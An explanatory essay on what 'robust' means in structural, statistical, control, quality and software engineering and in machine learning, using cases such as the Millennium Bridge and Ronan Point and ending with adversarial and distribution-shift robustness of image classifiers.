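# What robustness means, and whether it extends from engineering to social contexts

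## What is being claimed when something is called robust?

Robustness is the ability to keep some property or function steady while conditions change. In everyday speech, "robust" describes people in strong health and objects that withstand rough handling. Engineers apply the term to bridges and aircraft, statisticians to estimation methods, biologists to cells and ecosystems, and computer scientists to software and AI models. Some writers on policy and social science apply it to institutions, bodies of knowledge, and AI systems that operate among people.

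People who call things robust have not always agreed on what they mean. When robustness was becoming its own research field, Erica Jen, a mathematical biologist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the science writer Diana Steele that "everybody has an intuitive feeling as to what it means" but that nobody really had a working definition.

Someone who calls a coffee machine robust means that it keeps making decent coffee despite heavy use and careless handling. Listeners don't assume it would survive a fall down the stairs, because they know from experience what coffee machines are for and what usually happens to them. When a system is unfamiliar, listeners can't fill in these details, so the speaker has to specify four things: what should stay stable (the target), which change the system must withstand (the disturbance), the range of such changes over which the claim holds (the domain), and how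 far the target may move before the system no longer counts as robust (the tolerance). Specifying the tolerance also requires a baseline, the performance under normal conditions against which people measure the change.

### A bridge and its crowd

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, as many as 2,000 at a time. The deck swung sideways more than its designers expected, and many walkers held on to the balustrades for support. Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith, engineers at Arup, which engineered the bridge, describe the opening in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*. Staff let fewer people on the next day, but Taylor (2002) reports in *Dynamic Results* that the shaking still came back from time to time. The bridge closed on 12 June.

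Whether the bridge was robust to its crowd depends on which movement is the target. On the same afternoon, its vertical movement stayed within the limits the designers had predicted, but its sideways movement exceeded them.

The disturbance must be specified just as carefully. Walkers push sideways about a tenth as hard as they push down, and before 2000 engineers assumed that the sideways pushes of people walking out of step would have negligible effect. The Arup engineers blamed the swaying on people falling into step with the moving deck. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, reviewed reports from almost 30 bridges and argued that walking in step, where it happens at all, is a result of the swaying rather than its cause. On their account, uncoordinated walkers still push, on average, in the direction the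 deck is already moving. On either explanation, "a crowd" is too loose a description of what the bridge had to withstand, because the swaying came from a crowd responding to the deck. The engineering literature of the time contained no figures for the force involved. *Resilience and Robustness in Ecological Systems* (2018), by the risk governance organisation IRGC, uses Carlson and Doyle's phrase "robust, yet fragile" for this pattern, in which a system withstands one class of disturbances but remains exposed to others.

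The domain of the bridge has a sharp edge, and a short calculation shows where it lies. Damping is the property that makes a vibration die away. In simplified notation, Belykh and colleagues write the total damping D of a bridge with N people on it as

D = c + N × s

where c is the bridge's own damping and s is the average contribution of one walker. Over wide ranges of walking and bridge frequencies s is negative, so each additional person takes a little damping away. The total reaches zero at a critical number of people, N = −c/s. Below that number a sway fades. Above it a sway grows until people can no longer walk normally.

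This is why the Arup engineers warned in Ingenia that a bridge's good record under smaller crowds is no guide to how it will behave once the crowd reaches the critical size. Adding damping enlarges the domain, and other things being equal, twice the damping means twice the critical number. Arup designed the repair for two people per square metre over the whole deck, against 1.3 to 1.5 at the opening-day peak. Its tests showed that above about 1.8, people are packed so tightly that they walk with difficulty and push less. Workers fitted 91 dampers, The Hindu reports, and the bridge reopened in February 2002 after 2,000 volunteers had walked across it in a test. The engineers could calculate the critical number for any given design, but somebody still had to decide how large a crowd the bridge should be ready for. High damping is expensive, so the engineers expected that choice to need a good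 deal of discussion on future projects.

Tolerance involves a similar decision, because measuring how much a bridge moves does not determine how much movement is too much. The Millennium Bridge's sideways acceleration peaked at around 1.9 to 2.5 metres per second squared, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, crowds coming home from a hot-air balloon festival produced about a tenth of the Millennium Bridge's acceleration, and the trust that runs the bridge now closes it at the festival's peak times. The designers of the Squibb Park Bridge in Brooklyn wanted it to bounce lightly, and the movement became a safety concern only as it increased. Belykh and colleagues report all three cases.

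### Reliability, resilience, safety and antifragility

Several neighbouring words often stand in for robustness, and the bridge helps to keep them apart.

A system is reliable if it performs a required function under stated conditions for a stated time. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on managing AI risks, adopts a similar definition from an international standard. A footbridge that carries its usual commuters for thirty years without a fault is reliable. Its robustness matters when conditions differ from the usual ones.

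Resilience means recovering or adapting after a disturbance rather than staying stable through it. The Millennium Bridge was not robust to its opening crowd, but its sway died down each time the crowd thinned or stopped walking, and the bridge returned to service after about twenty months. But usage varies. NIST also counts withstanding an unexpected event as resilience, and earthquake engineers list robustness as one component of resilience, along with redundancy, resourcefulness and speed of recovery.

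Safety concerns danger to life, health, property or the environment. Something can be safe without being robust, and the reverse is also possible. A bridge with locked gates endangers no walkers, though its deck may still shake as easily as before. A bridge whose deck never moves may still have a railing so low that people can fall over it.

The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls things antifragile if they improve under shocks instead of merely surviving them. The shaking of the Millennium Bridge arguably improved bridge engineering, though not the bridge's deck, because it led engineers to a formula they had lacked.

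In *Stable or Robust*, Jen treats the mathematical concept of stability as narrower than robustness. In her account, stability theory addresses a restricted kind of disturbance, while robustness concerns whether a feature persists under different kinds of disturbance, several of which often occur at once. Studying robustness leads to topics such as learning and the ability to switch between functions. Jen considered natural, engineered and social systems together, so the idea that the term applies beyond engineering did not begin with AI policy.

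### Describing a thing and approving of it

A descriptive claim is about how things are, while a normative claim is about how they ought to be or whether they are acceptable. "With 2,000 people on it, the deck moves sideways by less than a centimetre" would be descriptive, and measurements could show it to be false. "The bridge is fit to reopen" is normative. A test in which volunteers walk across the bridge is relevant to the second claim but doesn't settle it, because somebody must also judge that the volunteers resemble future crowds in the ways that matter and that the remaining movement is small enough to tolerate.

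Robustness claims are only partly normative. People choose the target, the domain and the tolerance, and they choose them for reasons. Once those choices are made, whether the bridge deck stays within the tolerance is a matter of fact. Someone who thinks the tolerance is far too generous can still agree that the bridge meets it.

In ordinary talk, though, people usually use the word as praise. A programmers' lexicon defines *robust* as having a demonstrated ability to recover gracefully from the whole range of exceptional inputs in a given environment, and adds that the word also connotes elegance. Philosophers call words that describe and evaluate at once "thick concepts", and "robust" may be one of them. The praise is easy to understand when people want the thing that stays stable, but stability isn't good in itself. A smoke alarm that stays silent in every fire is extremely stable but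 useless. IRGC makes the related point that organisms and organisations must balance robustness, insofar as it means keeping things as they are, against exploration if they are to last in a changing environment.

### Where the system ends

For some purposes, "the bridge" has to include the people using it as well as the steel, aluminium and concrete considered so far. In 2010 more than 7,000 people filled a bridge over the Bassac River in Cambodia on their way to a water festival. The bridge swayed, people panicked, and 456 of them died in the stampede, according to a summary by Belykh and colleagues. An analysis of the structure alone would miss most of what went wrong, because the deaths depended on how the crowd interpreted the swaying. The number of people the organisers let on and the ways off the bridge presumably mattered too.

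A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, rules and organisations through which it works. The Clifton bridge, with its trust and its festival closures, is a small example. NIST describes every characteristic on its list of what makes AI trustworthy, from reliability to fairness, as an attribute of a sociotechnical system. For example, an AI model that flags suspicious scans affects patients only through the radiologist who reads the flag, the hospital's rules about second opinions, and the time staff have to follow them.

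The choice of system boundary is partly arbitrary. The damping formula includes the walkers in the same sum as the bridge's own damping, as though they were components of the system. A load table would list them as an external load. Both treatments are legitimate, but they give different answers about what was or was not robust.

### Three ways to extend the word

Two sentences show what the dispute over the wider use is about:

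- "The classifier keeps its accuracy in fog."
- "The system is robust from a social perspective."

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as camera images with and without a pedestrian. The sentence about fog names a target (accuracy) and a disturbance (fog), but leaves out the domain and the tolerance. The manufacturer could easily supply both by saying that the classifier gets 95 of 100 images right in clear air and loses no more than three percentage points when visibility drops to 100 metres. Anyone with enough labelled photographs taken in fog could then test this claim and possibly find it false.

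The sentence about a social perspective, which is close to the wording of the European Union's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, answers none of the four questions. Nobody can start testing the claim until the speaker answers them, and the speaker could mean at least three quite different things.

One is that social conditions are the disturbance. The target remains technical, such as the classifier's accuracy, but the changes it must withstand come from people: a new population of users, unfamiliar clothing, or deliberate attempts to fool the camera. This use stretches the meaning of "robust" least, because the claim has the same structure as the fog claim and only the source of the disturbance differs. The same kind of test applies, though it is harder to run. Arup's engineers could not look up how walkers push on a moving deck, so they put people on moving surfaces in two university laboratories,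 then sent a crowd of 100 across the bridge itself in July 2000, and worked out the force from the measured motion. People, unlike fog, may also change their behaviour once they know they are being classified.

A speaker might instead be counting people as part of the system. The claim is then that some result of the whole arrangement stays stable, such as the car not hitting anyone, and the whole may be robust even though a part of it is not. If the classifier fails in thick fog but recognises that it is failing, and an alert driver takes over in time, the car and driver together withstand a disturbance that the classifier alone does not. Similarly, the deck at Clifton still sways under a festival crowd, but the closure rule keeps the crowd off it. How robust this makes the arrangement depends again on the target, since the rule protects people from a swaying bridge by preventing them from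 crossing. Testing such a claim means watching the arrangement in use, running drills and studying incidents. A laboratory test of the classifier does not cover the driver's attention or the rule for when she should take over.

The most ambitious extension makes a social value the target, so that fairness, respect for people's rights or some other good has to stay stable. A speaker might mean that the classifier detects pedestrians of every skin colour about equally well, and that this stays true in fog, at night and in cities where nobody trained it. This claim is as testable as the one about accuracy, because "about equally well" can be defined as a maximum gap between detection rates. But people who agree that a system should be fair may reject that gap as a measure of fairness, and more testing will not settle their disagreement. A stable result can also be unfair. If the classifier misses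 one group twice as often as another in both clear weather and fog, the disparity is robust and the system is as unfair in fog as it was in clear weather. To claim that fairness is robust, a speaker must therefore also claim that the baseline was fair, which measuring change cannot establish.

These three readings can be combined. For example, a hospital might ask whether its model, doctors and complaints procedure together keep error rates similar across groups of patients when the population changes. Some speakers may have none of these readings in mind and may use "robust from a social perspective" to mean only that the system does no harm or that society can accept it. That claim is worth making and debating, but it doesn't specify what should stay stable or under what changes, so no one could test it by disturbing the system and observing the effect.

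## How do statisticians and engineers define robustness?

People in several technical fields needed an exact definition of "robust" long before anyone wrote guidelines for trustworthy AI, and each group wrote one to suit its own problem. Statisticians worried about messy data, control engineers about inaccurate models, manufacturers about products that varied, programmers about crashes, and structural engineers about buildings that collapsed.

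### Statistics

In the summer of 1947 George Box, a statistics student in London, worked in a chemical company's laboratory near Manchester. Machines bent samples of rubber and plastic until they broke, or rubbed them to measure how much weight they lost. The usual methods for comparing materials assumed that measurement errors were independent and followed the normal distribution, or bell curve. Box (1981), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled doubting both assumptions. A sample breaks at its weakest point, so breaking strengths were unlikely to follow a bell curve, and repeated wear measurements on one sample were unlikely to be independent.

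In a 1953 paper, George Box compared two kinds of statistical test. Tests on means check whether several groups have the same average, and tests on variances check whether they have the same spread. An analyst chooses how often a test may raise a false alarm, typically 5 times in 100, but the test is guaranteed to keep to that rate only if its assumptions hold. Box found that non-normal errors distorted the false-alarm rate of tests on variances far more than that of tests on means, and he called the tests on means more robust. By his own account, this was the first use of the word to mean insensitive to violated assumptions. Kafadar's *John Tukey and Robustness* also traces the term to this paper.

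Bartlett's test, which checks whether groups have equal variances, can give many false alarms when extreme errors are more common than under a bell curve. The test reduces the data to a single number. With ten large groups, a value above 16.9 counts as evidence of unequal variances. Heavy tails tend to increase the number by a factor of 1 + g/2, where g is the excess kurtosis, a measure of tail heaviness that is zero for a bell curve. When g is 2, the number tends to double, and a test meant to give 5 false alarms in 100 gives about 49. Some analysts ran Bartlett's test first to check whether they could safely compare means. Box likened this to going out in a rowing boat to see whether the sea was calm enough for an ocean liner, because comparisons of means are much less sensitive to departures from a bell curve than Bartlett's test is.

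Statisticians also apply the word to estimates. The measurements 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a mean and a median (middle value) of 12. Replacing 14 with 1,000 raises the mean to 209.2 but leaves the median at 12.

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber described mathematically the bad data that an estimate should withstand. He supposed that measurements come from a distribution

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH

where Φ is the normal distribution, ε is a known fraction, and H is an unknown distribution that produces the bad measurements. They don't have to be common to do harm. If the good measurements have a variance of 1, and one measurement in 100 comes from an H with ten times their standard deviation, the overall variance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. The variance of the sample mean therefore roughly doubles as well.

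Huber judged each estimate by its worst case, the largest variance it could have in large samples under any symmetric H. The best estimate by this standard is a compromise between the mean and the median. It is the number T that makes the sum of ρ(x − T) over all measurements x as small as possible, where

ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| < k, and ρ(t) = k|t| − k²/2 otherwise.

A measurement within a distance k of T pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance from T, as it would in a mean. A measurement farther away pulls only as hard as one at distance k. With k = 3, the estimate for the five original measurements is 12, and replacing 14 with either 1,000 or a million moves it to 12.25. A statistician who expects a larger fraction of bad data should choose a smaller k.

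When data really are normal, the median needs about 57 per cent more measurements than the mean to reach the same precision, so it isn't always the better choice. In his later book, which Cook quotes on his blog, Huber says a robust method should have good efficiency when the assumed model is right, perform only slightly worse after small deviations from it, and not fail catastrophically after somewhat larger ones.

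Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined the breakdown point, which is roughly the largest fraction of the data that can be arbitrarily wrong without making the estimate arbitrarily wrong too. The mean's breakdown point is zero, because one bad enough measurement can move the mean by any amount. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives the median's breakdown point for n measurements as (1/n) × ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, so for five measurements it is 2/5. If the three largest of the five are 12, 13 and 14, changing 13 and 14 to 1,000 leaves the median at 12, but changing 12 to 1,000 as well makes the median 1,000.

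Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, explained that he had wanted the breakdown point as a supplement to his main technique, which used a straight line to approximate the effect of a little contamination. He needed to know how much contamination there could be before the approximation became unreliable. As a rule of thumb, the approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half.

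Hampel also warned against treating the breakdown point as a fixed property of a method. He described a 1978 thesis in which Yves-Laurent Grize studied measures of correlation, or how closely two quantities vary together. For some distributions of the data, both Kendall's and Spearman's measures had a breakdown point of 1. In another situation, Kendall's was 0.29 and Spearman's was 0.21. The breakdown points also depended on how Grize measured the distance between good and contaminated data.

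In *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, Box (1979) defined a robust procedure as one whose answers are insensitive to departures from ideal assumptions "of a kind which occur in practice". Judging which departures matter therefore takes knowledge of the subject the data describe. In the same paper, Box argued that researchers were mistaken to emphasize ad hoc methods of robust estimation and should give more attention to the scientific models behind the data.

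### Control engineering

A cruise control measures a car's speed and adjusts the throttle to hold the speed the driver has set. Engineers design it using a mathematical model of the car, but the real car may differ from the model, for example when it carries four passengers and a roof box. If the controller reacts too strongly or too late, the car's speed can swing further and further above and below the set speed. Control engineers call the system stable if such swings die out, and robustly stable if they die out for every car that differs from the model by no more than a stated amount.

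The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in a general form in 1966, gives a condition for this. The engineer divides the system into two parts that feed signals to each other in a loop. One part, M, combines the controller with the model of the car. The other, Δ (delta), is the model error, the difference between the real car and the model. If M and Δ are each stable on their own, the whole loop is stable whenever

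‖M‖ × ‖Δ‖ < 1

where ‖M‖ is the gain of M, the largest factor by which M can amplify a signal of any frequency, and ‖Δ‖ is the gain of Δ.

Following a signal around the loop shows why this works. Let q be the product of the two gains. A signal of size d has a size of at most qd after one trip around the loop, q²d after two trips, and so on. If q is below 1, the total is at most

d + qd + q²d + … = d/(1 − q).

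With q = 0.8, for example, the total never exceeds five times the original signal. If q is 1 or more, the total has no such limit and the theorem doesn't guarantee stability, although a particular loop may still be stable.

Suppose ‖M‖ is 4 and the engineer expresses the model error as a fraction of the model's response. The loop is then stable for every car whose response differs from the model's by less than 25 per cent at every frequency. This proof covers more cars than test drives could, but it doesn't show that real cars stay within 25 per cent, so the engineer has to judge that from measurements and experience. If she knows more about the error than its size, for instance that only the car's mass is uncertain, she can often prove stability over a wider range.

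A cruise control that never moved the throttle would satisfy the stability condition for every model error, because its gain ‖M‖ would be zero, but it wouldn't control the speed. Engineers therefore also specify how closely the car must follow the set speed, and look for controllers that meet this requirement across the set of model errors.

Aiming only for the best performance on the model is risky too. In 1978 John Doyle showed that a standard method for designing optimal controllers does not guarantee any margin for model error. Some of the resulting controllers become unstable after a very small change in the system they control. The sample mean has a similar weakness. It is the most precise estimate when errors are exactly normal, but it can be a terrible one when they are only approximately normal.

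### Quality engineering

Manufacturers can often design a product so that variations in materials or production affect it less. In the 1950s, a Japanese tile maker had a kiln that heated unevenly, so tiles from different positions varied in size. Rebuilding the kiln would have been expensive, so engineers added lime to the clay instead, which made tile size depend much less on temperature. Genichi Taguchi, the Japanese engineer whose methods this story usually illustrates, called the approach parameter design.

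Engineers start parameter design by separating two kinds of influence on the product. Control factors are those the manufacturer can set cheaply, such as the clay recipe. Noise factors are difficult or expensive to control, such as the position of a tile in the kiln or the weather where customers will use it. Engineers make trial batches with several combinations of control factors and expose each combination to the same range of noise. They choose the combination whose results vary least, then adjust a factor that changes the average but has little effect on the variation.

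In an invented example, the target width is 100 mm. From the coolest part of the kiln to the hottest, recipe A gives widths of 98, 100 and 102 mm, and recipe B gives 103.5, 104 and 104.5 mm. Recipe B is the better choice, even though recipe A's average is already on target, because a smaller mould can bring recipe B's tiles down to about 99.5, 100 and 100.5 mm. No change of mould will make recipe A's tiles equal in size.

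Taguchi expressed the advantage as a loss,

L = c(y − m)²

where y is the actual width, m is the target width and c converts squared millimetres into money. The average loss is 2.67c for recipe A and, after the change of mould, 0.17c for recipe B, a sixteenth as much. A tile loses value gradually as it departs from the target, so a tile just inside the permitted limits is hardly better than one just outside.

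Taguchi's loss function has no natural cut-off between robust and non-robust products. One design is more robust than another if noise changes its performance less. Engineers still have to choose which noise factors to include in the trials and what cost to assign to a deviation. They may, for instance, leave out rough handling during delivery because it is hard to reproduce. In the 1980s, Box and other statisticians criticised Taguchi's choice of experiments and the "signal-to-noise ratios" he used to rank designs, but supported his aim of making products insensitive to noise.

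### Software engineering

A 1990 glossary of software terms from the IEEE, an international association of engineers, defined robustness as the degree to which a system or component functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions in its environment. A user who types letters into a date field supplies an invalid input, and a full disk is a stressful condition. Correct functioning is harder to define. If a user asks for the appointments on 31 February, a calendar program might display an error message, ask for another date, or assume that the user meant 3 March. A programmer has to decide which of these is correct before anyone can count failures.

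Fuzz testing avoids most of that decision. During a thunderstorm in 1988, Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin noticed that noise on his telephone line was adding stray characters to his commands and crashing ordinary programs. He and his students then fed random characters to the programs supplied with several versions of the Unix operating system. On each version, between a quarter and a third of the programs they tried crashed or froze. The testers didn't need to know what each program was supposed to do, because hardly anyone thinks a program should crash or freeze when it receives garbage. But the test only detects crashes and freezes, so a program that returns a wrong answer passes.

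Ballista, which Philip Koopman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, tests software more systematically. It calls the functions that an operating system offers to other programs, using combinations of valid and exceptional values. A function that reads from a file, for example, takes as inputs the file, the memory address where the contents should go, and the number of bytes to read. Ballista might supply a closed file, an impossible memory address, or a byte count of minus one. Ten values for each input would make 1,000 combinations.

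Koopman's team ranked failures by severity. The worst were calls that crashed the whole machine, followed by calls that froze or killed one program, and then calls that reported success for an impossible request or reported the wrong error. False reports of success are hard to detect automatically, so the team compared operating systems. If one reported an error and another reported success for the same request, the second had probably failed.

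Each function's failure rate is the share of combinations that fail, and the operating system's score is the average of those rates. But a rate of 10 per cent doesn't mean that one call in ten fails in ordinary use, because ordinary programs rarely request minus one byte. The average also gives constantly used functions the same weight as rarely used ones. Programmers disagree about whether stopping a program after an illegal request is a failure. Some prefer stopping it, because that exposes a mistake they might overlook if they only got an error code.

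### Structural engineering

Ronan Point was a 22-storey block of council flats in east London. On the morning of 16 May 1968, when the building was barely two months old, gas exploded in a flat on the 18th floor. According to London Museum's *Built to fail*, the blast was relatively minor, but the south-east corner of the tower collapsed and five people died. Inside Housing reports four dead and 17 injured.

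The builders had assembled the block from concrete panels without a separate frame. According to *Guidance on the design for structural robustness* (Andre, Anghileri and colleagues, 2024), each floor rested on the walls directly beneath it, and friction alone held many of the joints together. The explosion blew out part of an outer wall. The structure above lost its support and fell, and the impact brought down the corner below. The public inquiry called this kind of failure "progressive collapse".

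According to the housing minister's statement on the inquiry's report (Hansard, 1968), the inquiry blamed the design and not the workmanship, though Andre and colleagues note that signs of poor workmanship appeared when workers later dismantled the tower. The local authority had certified that the block complied with the by-laws then in force. Building's *What went wrong and why* reports that most structural engineers who worked on tall blocks of this type had not considered progressive collapse.

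The inquiry found that strong wind or fire, as well as gas, could have started a progressive collapse, according to UNC Charlotte. Following a 1952 code, the designers had allowed for winds of 63 miles per hour, but winds of 105 miles per hour were likely about once in sixty years at a height of 200 feet. The inquiry recommended tying the panels together with steel and using layouts in which other parts of the building could carry the load if one part failed. The minister expected engineers to examine up to 200 blocks.

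Britain revised its rules, and similar ideas later entered the Eurocodes, the common European standards for structural design. SteelConstruction.info's *Structural robustness* quotes the 2006 Eurocode on accidental loads, which defines robustness as a structure's ability to withstand fire, explosions, impact or the consequences of human error without damage disproportionate to the original cause. In a robust tower, a gas explosion may wreck a flat and the wall beside it without bringing down the corner of the building.

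For medium-sized buildings, such as blocks of flats with five to fifteen storeys, engineers can tie the structure together horizontally and vertically. Alternatively, they can calculate the damage that would result from losing each column or section of load-bearing wall, one at a time, on every storey. The recommended limit on that damage is 15 per cent of the floor area or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, in each of two adjacent storeys. Taller buildings such as Ronan Point need a systematic risk assessment.

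If removing a column would cause more damage than the limit allows, engineers must make that column strong enough to withstand a recommended load of 34 kilonewtons per square metre. The figure goes back to the explosion at Ronan Point, where estimates of the pressure range from 14 to 83 kilonewtons per square metre. Inside Housing reports that, in a test for the inquiry, a critical joint of the kind used there failed at about 12 kilonewtons per square metre (1.8 pounds per square inch).

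Tying a structure together does not always make it more robust. Andre and colleagues compare two bridges. Continuous steel tendons linked the spans of the Haengju Bridge in Seoul, and when a temporary support failed in 1992, the damage spread through ten spans. When a ship hit the Tasman Bridge in Hobart in 1975, only the two nearest spans were damaged, because its tendons did not run from one span to the next.

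### Who decides what is disproportionate?

Several people and institutions share the decision. A European committee writes the Eurocodes and recommends figures such as the 15 per cent limit, but each country may choose its own. For an individual building, the designer, the client and the relevant authority agree on which events to consider. Where no figure applies, designers can interpret "disproportionate" for themselves. Andre and colleagues call disproportionate collapse "simply a subjective judgment" about the consequences of some initial damage. Future residents influence the decision only through the client or the authority, if at all.

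The answer also depends on what the damage is compared with. In 1995 a truck bomb destroyed three columns of the Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City, and almost half of the building collapsed. Andre and colleagues count this as disproportionate, although records show that the building was extremely well designed. The collapse was certainly large compared with the loss of three columns, but it is less obviously out of proportion to a truck bomb. Some engineers avoid this ambiguity by defining robustness as insensitivity to local failure, whatever its cause, so they would compare the collapse only with the loss of the columns.

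Committees also decide which causes to leave out. JCSS's *Annex A*, guidance from an international committee on structural safety, does not cover terrorism or war, on the grounds that a sufficiently destructive attack can always succeed. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, the newer Eurocode wording refers more broadly to "unforeseen adverse events", and the definition was very difficult to include in the standards. The reference work's example of proportionate damage is a local collapse that does not spread.

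The new edition of BSI's *Eurocode 1* (2025) moves the design strategies for robustness from the part on accidental loads to the general part on structural design. Britain will withdraw the old edition on 30 March 2028. Countries can still set their own safety values, so two governments can reach different answers about the same building.

### What the five definitions share

All five definitions need a stated target, a set of disturbances and a limit on how far the target may move. In every field, the definition also leaves some choices to the people who use it.

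| Field | Target | Disturbances | Bound | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | A false-alarm rate or an estimate | Wrong assumptions and bad data | A limit on the error, for example in the worst case | Which deviations occur in practice, and how much precision to give up |
| Control engineering | Stability of the loop | Model errors up to a stated size | Swings must die out | How wrong the model could be |
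| Quality engineering | A product's performance | Noise in materials, production and use | Average loss, the lower the better | Which noise to test, and what a deviation costs |
| Software engineering | Correct function | Invalid inputs and stressful conditions | No failures, or a low failure rate | What a correct response to a bad input is |
| Structural engineering | The extent of damage | Accidents, errors or the loss of a part | Damage in proportion to its cause | Which events to consider, and what is proportionate |

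The evidence for a claim of robustness varies between fields. A control engineer can prove that a loop is stable for every model error below a certain size, and Huber could prove what the worst case was over every symmetric contaminating distribution H. A fuzz tester can try only some of the possible inputs, so a program that survives a million random files may still crash on the next one. Structural engineers calculate what happens to a building when one column is removed, but an explosion may destroy two.

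## How does machine learning define robustness?

A machine-learning model learns its task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. A model that detects pneumonia, for instance, learns from X-rays that doctors have labelled. Its developers can measure how often it is right on other X-rays from the same source, but they may not know which features it relies on. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a pneumonia model that achieved good results by exploiting irrelevant details, such as hooks at the edges of the images. Such a model is likely to make mistakes in a hospital whose X-rays lack those details.

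Freiesleben and Grote also note that three of the field's most influential textbooks have no index entry for robustness. Researchers who do define the word usually have one of two problems in mind, either that someone alters the input on purpose or that the data differs from the training examples for ordinary reasons, such as a new camera.

### Changes chosen by an attacker

Very small changes to an input can make a model fail if an attacker chooses them well. A simple image classifier might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, add up the results, and report a pedestrian if the total is above zero. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the total by only 0.0001. But an attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount,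 which lowers the total by 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.01. A classifier can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail against an attacker whose changes are no larger.

Adversarial robustness is stability against someone who alters the input to cause an error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, defined it by the worst case. They started from the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a model gives a bad answer. Here θ stands for the numbers the model has learned, x for an input such as a photograph, and y for the correct answer. Developers normally choose θ to make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each loss with the largest loss an attacker could cause:

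ρ(θ) = average over all (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The attacker may add any change δ from the set S. For images, S often contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount ε. To calculate ρ, a researcher finds the change in S that produces the largest loss on each photograph, then averages those losses. Training a robust model means choosing θ to make ρ as small as possible. Huber judged statistical estimates in much the same way, by the largest variance that any permitted kind of bad data could cause.

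Finding the worst change is the hard part, because nobody can try every δ. Calculus shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method calculates these directions once and changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recalculates the directions after each one, and brings the image back inside S whenever a step leads out of it.

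Neither method is certain to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues ran the second from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, and for each image the final losses were close together. This suggests that much worse changes are hard to find by such methods, but the researchers acknowledged that some might exist. In 2017 their best models had an accuracy of 46 per cent on small colour photographs and more than 89 per cent on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks they tried. These figures are upper limits on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack could lower them.

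Choosing S also takes judgement. Mądry and colleagues wanted it to contain images that look alike to people, and said that better measures of visual similarity were still needed. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees hardly affects what a person sees, but can change many pixels by much more than ε. A model that is robust to every change in S may therefore still fail on the rotated photograph.

### Certified radius

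*Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) defines a classifier's pointwise robustness as the smallest distance ε at which it is no longer robust at a given input. This distance differs from one image to another. A successful attack shows that it is no larger than the change the attacker made. A certified radius gives a lower bound, because it comes with a proof that no change smaller than the radius can alter the classifier's answer.

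Cohen and colleagues described one way to obtain such a proof in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The developer makes many copies of an image and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel of each copy. An ordinary classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the final answer. This voting procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier.

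Suppose the ordinary classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies "pedestrian". An attacker now changes the original image by a distance r, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The noisy copies of the altered image are still much like the noisy copies of the original, so the vote can't change much if r is small compared with σ. In the worst case the share of "pedestrian" labels falls to

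Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a value from the standard bell curve lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. "Pedestrian" keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true whenever r is smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius. If σ is 0.5 and 90 per cent of the copies receive the label "pedestrian", R is about 0.64, and at 99 per cent it is about 1.16. A radius of 0.64 covers changing one pixel by just under 0.64, or all 10,000 pixels by just under 0.0064 each. The calculation assumes that all the other copies receive the same rival label. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) also gives a version that uses the runner-up label's actual share, which can make the radius larger.

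The proof applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the ordinary one inside it. The developer has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the stated radius has a small chance of being too large. Adding more noise increases σ, but it also makes the pedestrian harder to recognise, which tends to reduce p. A certificate for one photograph does not guarantee the result for another.

### Changes that nobody chose

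Many failures involve no attacker. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that did as well as certified eye doctors during development. In a field study at clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was not ideal. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

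Researchers can imitate some shifts by editing photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It measures performance under common corruptions rather than the worst changes an attacker could find. A classifier can become more robust to common changes without becoming robust to attacks. One defence that attackers had already learned to bypass still made a classifier considerably more stable under common perturbations.

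*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) scores models on images with 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Developers must not train their models on any of the 75 combinations. For each type, a model's corruption error is the sum of its error rates at the five levels, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older reference model. The *relative* corruption error first subtracts each model's error rate on clean images, so it compares how much accuracy the two models lose when images are corrupted.

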